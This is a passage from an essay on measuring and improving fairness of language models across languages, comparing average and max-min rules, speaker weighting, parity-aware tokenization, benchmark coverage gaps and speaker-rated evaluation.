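Hu, Vulić and Korhonen wanted to separate a model's unevenness from the difficulty of the languages and tests. They fitted a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a general level, a language effect, a task effect, a model effect and noise. Leaving out the model effect and noise gives the score a typical model would achieve in that language on that task, which they call the performance potential. They then divided each actual score by the potential, so a model that scores 60 where 50 is typical has a ratio of 1.2. They measure disparity as the standard deviation of a model's ratios divided by their mean.

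They applied this to 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. GPT-4 had a higher mean ratio than mBERT (1.07 against 1.04) but also more disparity (0.23 against 0.19). A model can therefore perform better overall without being fairer, although performance and fairness improved together across three successive OpenAI models. The results were much less sensitive to single scores than max-min is. When the researchers removed the ten worst-fitting scores, the performance ranking stayed the same and only two models swapped places in the disparity ranking.

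This idea of fairness is more lenient than max-min. The estimated potential is about 80 for Dutch and 23 for Wolof. A model with those scores would have a ratio of 1 in both languages and show no disparity, because other models also do badly in Wolof. The authors defend this as equal opportunity, given current resources. The ratio can show that one model does worse in Wolof than others do, but not that the whole field neglects the language.

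Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models with downloadable weights on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. After allowing for the model and the benchmark, scores typically differed between languages by 8 or 9 points. Script, language family, available resources and distance from English accounted for 79% of the variance between languages in tests of understanding and 92% in tests of reasoning. The best single predictor was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English, but this correlation doesn't prove that greater similarity would raise scores.

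Two of their results help explain when the average and max-min rules disagree. The models largely agreed on which languages were hard (median agreement was about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the same language comes last for every model, as Thai did in entity recognition, max-min chooses the model that is best in that language. In tests of understanding, general differences between models made up 67% of the variance in scores, while strengths of particular models in particular languages made up only 7%, so a model that is better overall tends to be better in most languages, including the hardest. In reasoning, the largest share (46%) came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, which is another reason to apply either rule to one benchmark at a time.

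*DEPART* gives scores for the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues rather than for single languages, pooling understanding and reasoning. The rules can still be compared on three of its models:

| Model | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 | Average of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.513 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.793 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.646 | 0.694 | 0.808 | 0.621 |
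| Sarvam-105B | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.747 | 0.618 |

The average rule selects Qwen3.5-122B, the largest of the seven models. Max-min selects Sarvam-105B, from an Indian developer, because it leads by 0.001 in class 1, even though it trails Qwen by 0.176 in class 4. Few people would knowingly accept that tradeoff. The class averages also hide each model's worst language, so comparing individual languages could give a different result.

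### From choosing models to building them

Developers can also use max-min when training a model. In 2021 a group working on machine translation did this with distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to perform well under the least favourable weighting of the languages within set limits. This resembles the game from the 2021 paper in which an opponent picks the weights, except that the developer adjusts the model instead of picking one from a list.

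A more recent use of the max-min rule is in the tokenizer. Commercial services often charge by the token, so a language whose text breaks into more tokens costs more to use. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a tokenizer, starts with single bytes. It repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Most of the frequent pairs come from the languages with the most text, so those languages get the shortest token sequences.

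Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed how the algorithm selects each merge:

1. Measure how well the current tokenizer compresses each language, preferably on translations of the same sentences.
2. Find the language with the worst compression.
3. Merge the adjacent pair that is most frequent in that language's training text.
4. Apply the merge to the text of every language, and repeat.

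If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English, 30 in Hindi and 60 in Burmese, the next merge comes from Burmese, even if some English pair is far more common. The goal is to find the list of merges *m* that achieves max<sub>m</sub> min<sub>ℓ</sub> CR(ℓ; m), where CR is the compression rate in language ℓ. Choosing one merge at a time only approximates that goal. Using translated sentences makes compression rates largely comparable across languages, because the content is the same in each.

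Here too, max-min can keep choosing a language that no longer improves with more merges, while the others gain nothing. Foroutan and colleagues therefore offer a version that limits how often the algorithm can choose one language within a recent window of merges. Another version uses the ordinary method for the first merges and max-min for the later ones, so developers can decide how much overall compression to give up.

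In experiments with sets of 30 and 60 languages, the new method reduced inequality in token costs by up to 89%, measured by the Gini coefficient, with negligible loss of overall compression. Models trained with the new tokenizer performed about as well on 12 multilingual benchmarks as models trained with the ordinary one, so the measured benefit is a fairer distribution of cost and speed rather than a general gain in accuracy.

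## Whether fairness is owed to languages or to their speakers

A model's score profile gives each language one score per task, whether the language has a billion speakers or a thousand. Choudhury and Deshpande called the assumption behind this "language as an entity". They recognised that it needed a defence, because theories of distributive justice normally concern people, as individuals or in groups.

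### The case for treating a language as an entity

The researchers contrasted two views. In the first, a language stands for the people who use technology in it, so fairness depends on how much the technology helps them. Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to that. Speakers of some languages might benefit far more from a predictive keyboard or speech recognition than from a system that labels parts of speech. In the second view, a language matters in its own right, with an identity made up of its vocabulary, grammar, structural features and available resources, so it makes sense to test every language on the same fixed set of linguistic tasks and compare the scores.

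Choudhury and Deshpande adopted the second view mainly for a practical reason. They accepted that if a language stands for its users, usefulness to those users is the true measure, but the benchmarks of the time didn't measure it. They added that researchers working on multilingual models already treated languages as entities. These points explain their choice but don't show that a language can be owed anything. Choudhury's later work is closer to the first view. In *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English*, Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) cite the 2021 paper when they describe weak performance in low-resource languages as a form of allocational harm, an unfair distribution of resources and opportunities between groups of people.

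Whether fairness is owed to languages or to their speakers matters more for the average rule than for max-min. Suppose a language's score measures how well the model serves each of its speakers. The worst-served person then speaks the worst-served language, so max-min selects the same model whether it compares languages or people. The average rule can select a different model. For example, if one model scores 85 on the first language and 60 on the second, and another scores 78 and 66, the first model has the higher average over languages, 72.5 against 72. But if 70% of the people speak the second language, the second model has the higher average over people, 69.6 against 67.5.

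The views also differ under max-min when a model serves speakers of one language unequally. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, found that question answering worked about 10% less well for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya, a gap that a single Swahili score does not show. When people speak two languages, a low score in one may matter little to them if they can use the other. Someone who values languages for their own sake would still want to improve the lower score.

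### Luck and desert

Choudhury and Deshpande also considered judging a gap between languages by whether luck or work caused it. Luck includes similarity to a well-resourced language. For example, a model trained on English does better in Dutch than in Japanese because Dutch is more like English, an advantage nobody earned. Work is the effort and money researchers have put into labelled data. On one version of this account, a gap caused by grammatical difference is unfair, while a gap caused by a shortage of training data is acceptable.

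The paper seems to use "desert", meaning what a language deserves, in two ways. Section 2.3 treats all languages as equally deserving, and uses desert to support giving them equal weight or counting only gains above a common baseline. In section 3.4, what a language deserves depends on the work done, so the "desert principle" allows unequal scores if unequal work explains them. Section 2.3 mentions this second position too, as a finer distinction between luck and work. It also suggests that if differences in resources are pure luck, a libertarian would weight languages by their resources, which would favour languages that had been lucky.

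The version in section 3.4 is clearer, but people and institutions do the work, not languages, and some can afford much more of it than others. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicts the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers does. If work depends on wealth, many of the gaps this version permits also come from luck, at least for the speakers. Choudhury and Deshpande's final recommendations don't rely on what anyone deserves.

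### Weighting languages by their speakers

Blasi and colleagues devised a measure that can give equal weight to languages, equal weight to speakers, or something in between. They first define a language's utility, *u<sub>l</sub>*, as its score divided by the best possible score. If no such maximum is known, they divide by the score of the best-performing language. They then weight each language by its demand, *d<sub>l</sub>*, which depends on its number of speakers, *n<sub>l</sub>*, and a parameter τ:

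d<sub>l</sub> = n<sub>l</sub><sup>τ</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> n<sub>k</sub><sup>τ</sup>

M<sub>τ</sub> = Σ<sub>l</sub> d<sub>l</sub>u<sub>l</sub>

The result, M<sub>τ</sub>, runs from 0, where nobody benefits, to 1, where the technology is perfect in every language. A language's weight is its share of all speakers when τ = 1, and every language has the same weight when τ = 0.

Suppose there are only two languages. One has 500 million speakers and a utility of 0.8, and the other has 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.3. A developer can perfect the technology in one of them and wants to raise M<sub>τ</sub> as much as possible.

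| τ | Weight of larger language | Weight of smaller language | Gain from perfecting larger | Gain from perfecting smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0.191 | 0.030 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.350 |

The smaller language takes priority over the larger one only when τ falls below about 0.2. Among real languages, Blasi and colleagues' method favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish when τ is high and speaker numbers carry more weight. Intermediate values favour languages with many speakers and poor technology, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Values near zero favour languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

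This is still an average rule. Choudhury and Deshpande found the weights for such a rule hard to justify, and although τ now supplies them, someone has to choose τ. No value of τ gives extra weight to low scores. In the example, the smaller language has priority at τ = 0 only because it has more room for improvement. If the developer could raise either language's utility by only 0.1, the two would tie at τ = 0 and the larger language would have priority at any higher value.

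In practice, model development follows neither principle closely. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues counted the models available for each language on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them (*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, 2026). Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in the number of models, on a logarithmic scale. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. These counts show where developers put effort but don't measure how well the models work.

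In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) applied the measure at τ = 1 to English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Their speaker counts, which include second- and third-language speakers, range from 1.6 million for Bodo to 692 million for Hindi. Hindi therefore has 44% of the weight and Bodo 0.1%. Fine-tuning the larger version of MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, on Hindi instead of English raised its average M<sub>1</sub> over four tasks from 0.58 to 0.61.

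Weighting languages by their number of speakers need not mean giving most of the labelled examples to the largest languages. Khanuja and colleagues searched for the best way to divide a fixed number of labelled examples between seven languages, judging each division by a combination of M<sub>1</sub> and equality. The best division was close to even, because the first examples in a language help most. In recognising names, MuRIL reached an M<sub>1</sub> of 0.74 with 1,000 examples split evenly, compared with 0.71 with 10,000 examples in English.

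Khanuja and colleagues also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all languages have the same score and approaches 1 when a single language has all the benefit. The best models averaged about 0.76. This figure mainly reflects missing tests, although they took it as evidence of large disparities in performance. Most of the languages had no test data, and the calculation evidently gives those languages a score of zero. The inference task had tests in only 3 of the 23 languages, so its coefficient would be 0.87 even if a model scored the same in all three, and the reported values were 0.87 and 0.88. When they included only tested languages, the best averages fell to about 0.04.

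### Languages without a score

Missing tests are a more serious problem for max-min, which was meant to protect the worst-served languages. Those languages often have no test score, so they can't affect the choice of model. Counting missing scores as zero doesn't help, because every model would then have the same minimum.

In 2022 the laboratory proposed predicting the missing scores. Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets*, looked at 18 multilingual datasets and found that the median dataset covered 11 languages, while the most common models supported about 100. They trained statistical models to predict mBERT's score in a language from several facts:

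- the amount of text in that language in mBERT's training data
- how finely the tokenizer splits its words
- how many word pieces it shares with the pivot language
- how similar the two languages are in grammar, sounds, ancestry and location
- the number of labelled examples in the pivot language.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one language at a time, predicting its score from the others and comparing the prediction with the real score. One predictor, XGBoost, combines many decision trees, and the other, group lasso, is a linear method that learns from several tasks at once. They compared both with two simpler estimates, the average score in the other languages and mBERT's score on a machine translation of the test. The table gives each method's average error in points.

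| Test | Average of other languages | Translated test | XGBoost | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 7.18 | 3.85 | 5.46 | 3.06 |
| XNLI (inference) | 5.32 | 2.70 | 3.36 | 3.93 |
| XQuAD (question answering) | 6.89 | 3.42 | 5.41 | 4.53 |
| TyDiQA (question answering) | 7.82 | 7.77 | 5.04 | 4.73 |

Translation gave the best estimates on XNLI and XQuAD, but those tests are human translations from English. On TyDiQA, whose questions were written separately in each language, translation was hardly better than the plain average, while group lasso cut the error to 4.73 points. TyDiQA is the better guide to languages with no test, because its questions are closer to what people ask in their own language.

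An error of nearly 5 points is still large for choosing between models, since differences of less than a point in the minimum sometimes decided the max-min choice in the XTREME results. Taking the lowest of a hundred predictions makes this worse, because it tends to pick out languages whose scores the method has underestimated. The published errors may also understate the error for untested languages, since they come from languages that already have tests. Earlier work had found that such predictors do poorly on languages very unlike those they were trained on, and many untested languages are very unlike them. The features also describe languages and data, not the model, so the predictions would probably miss a surprise such as XLM-R's low score in Korean. Predictions seem more useful for deciding where to build the next test than for choosing a model.

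### What the tests cover in 2026

In October 2026 the laboratory published *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract details from the papers, such as the languages covered and whether the content was translated, and then checked the results by hand.

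Many more languages now have tests, but most have very few. Of the 219 languages in the audit, 65% belong to the two lowest of the six resource classes. Languages in the top class have tests for a median of 14 types of task, while those in the bottom three classes typically have tests for only 1 to 3. In the bottom class, translation and sentiment or other classification make up over half of the entries, while coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each. The audit is inconsistent about how many languages appear in only one dataset, giving both 36% and 48 of 219 (22%).

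The case for treating languages as entities relied on testing every language on the same tasks, so these gaps weaken it. Finding the minimum score over all 219 languages would mean comparing a translation score in one language with a reasoning score in another. Using only the tasks that all the languages share would leave little to compare.

Much of the material also comes from English. Of the dataset-language pairs that Uppadhyay and colleagues counted, 56% contained translations from English, while speakers of the language had written 36% from scratch. Only 35% of the datasets are translations, so translated datasets must cover more languages on average. This complicates fair comparison, because translated tests are easier to compare between languages but may leave out what speakers need.

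Scores can also be misleading if a model has seen the test during training. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked seven recent models for this by comparing their results on original and paraphrased test items. They found signs of memorisation in 68% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, and none on MILU, a newer test in Indian languages. In a separate check, the models identified the original wording of PAWS-X items 48% of the time in English and 30% in other languages, where guessing would score 20%. Memorisation may therefore exaggerate English's lead, but the check is less reliable in languages with little data.

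Developers don't always use the existing tests. Of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 35% reported no multilingual dataset, and only four reported testing safety in several languages. For many current models, too few results are public to apply either the average rule or max-min.

### Asking speakers directly

Samiksha is a project by the laboratory and two non-profit organisations, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project. It tries to measure how useful models are to speakers, which Choudhury and Deshpande had considered impossible with the benchmarks of 2021. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version for health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

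The researchers began by interviewing five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes an answer useful. Fifteen paid workers, five for each language, then wrote 810 questions. One was whether papaya leaves help with dengue, and another was how to control diabetes without tablets. Three models answered every question. Of the 23 native speakers who judged the answers, 12 had also helped to write the questions. The judges rated each answer for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose the better answer in each pair.

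The speakers preferred Qwen3 overall, with the Indian model Sarvam-M second and Llama 3.1 last. Hamna and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Sarvam-M to judge the answers. Both gave nearly every answer high marks, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the speakers' (about 0.13) and more strongly with each other's (about 0.40). A strong correlation is hard to get when almost all marks are high, but there was also disagreement about which model was better. In all three languages, the speakers preferred Qwen3 to Sarvam-M, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Since the speakers and GPT-4o each had the same favourite in every language, the average rule and max-min would pick the same model, so the choice of judge made more difference than the choice of rule.

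Samiksha comes closer to measuring usefulness than a test of grammar or inference does, but it measures what speakers think of an answer rather than the results of following it. It had no reference answers from doctors, and the raters said that accuracy was hard to judge, so a fluent answer with bad medical advice could score well. The 15 people who wrote the questions were 19 to 36 years old, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 had studied beyond high school, so their needs may differ from those of the poorer and rural communities that the health organisations serve. All three languages have tens of millions of speakers. Extending the method to small languages would require new questions and raters for each, and AI judges agree too weakly with the human raters to replace them yet.

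The method also makes comparisons between languages harder. The three models answered the same Malayalam questions, so speakers' preferences between them are informative. But speakers of each language wrote their own questions and judged the answers by their own standards, and ratings varied about 1.5 times as much in Malayalam as in Hindi. A lower average in Malayalam could mean worse answers, harder questions or stricter raters. Max-min requires identifying the worst-served language, which can't be done from these ratings.
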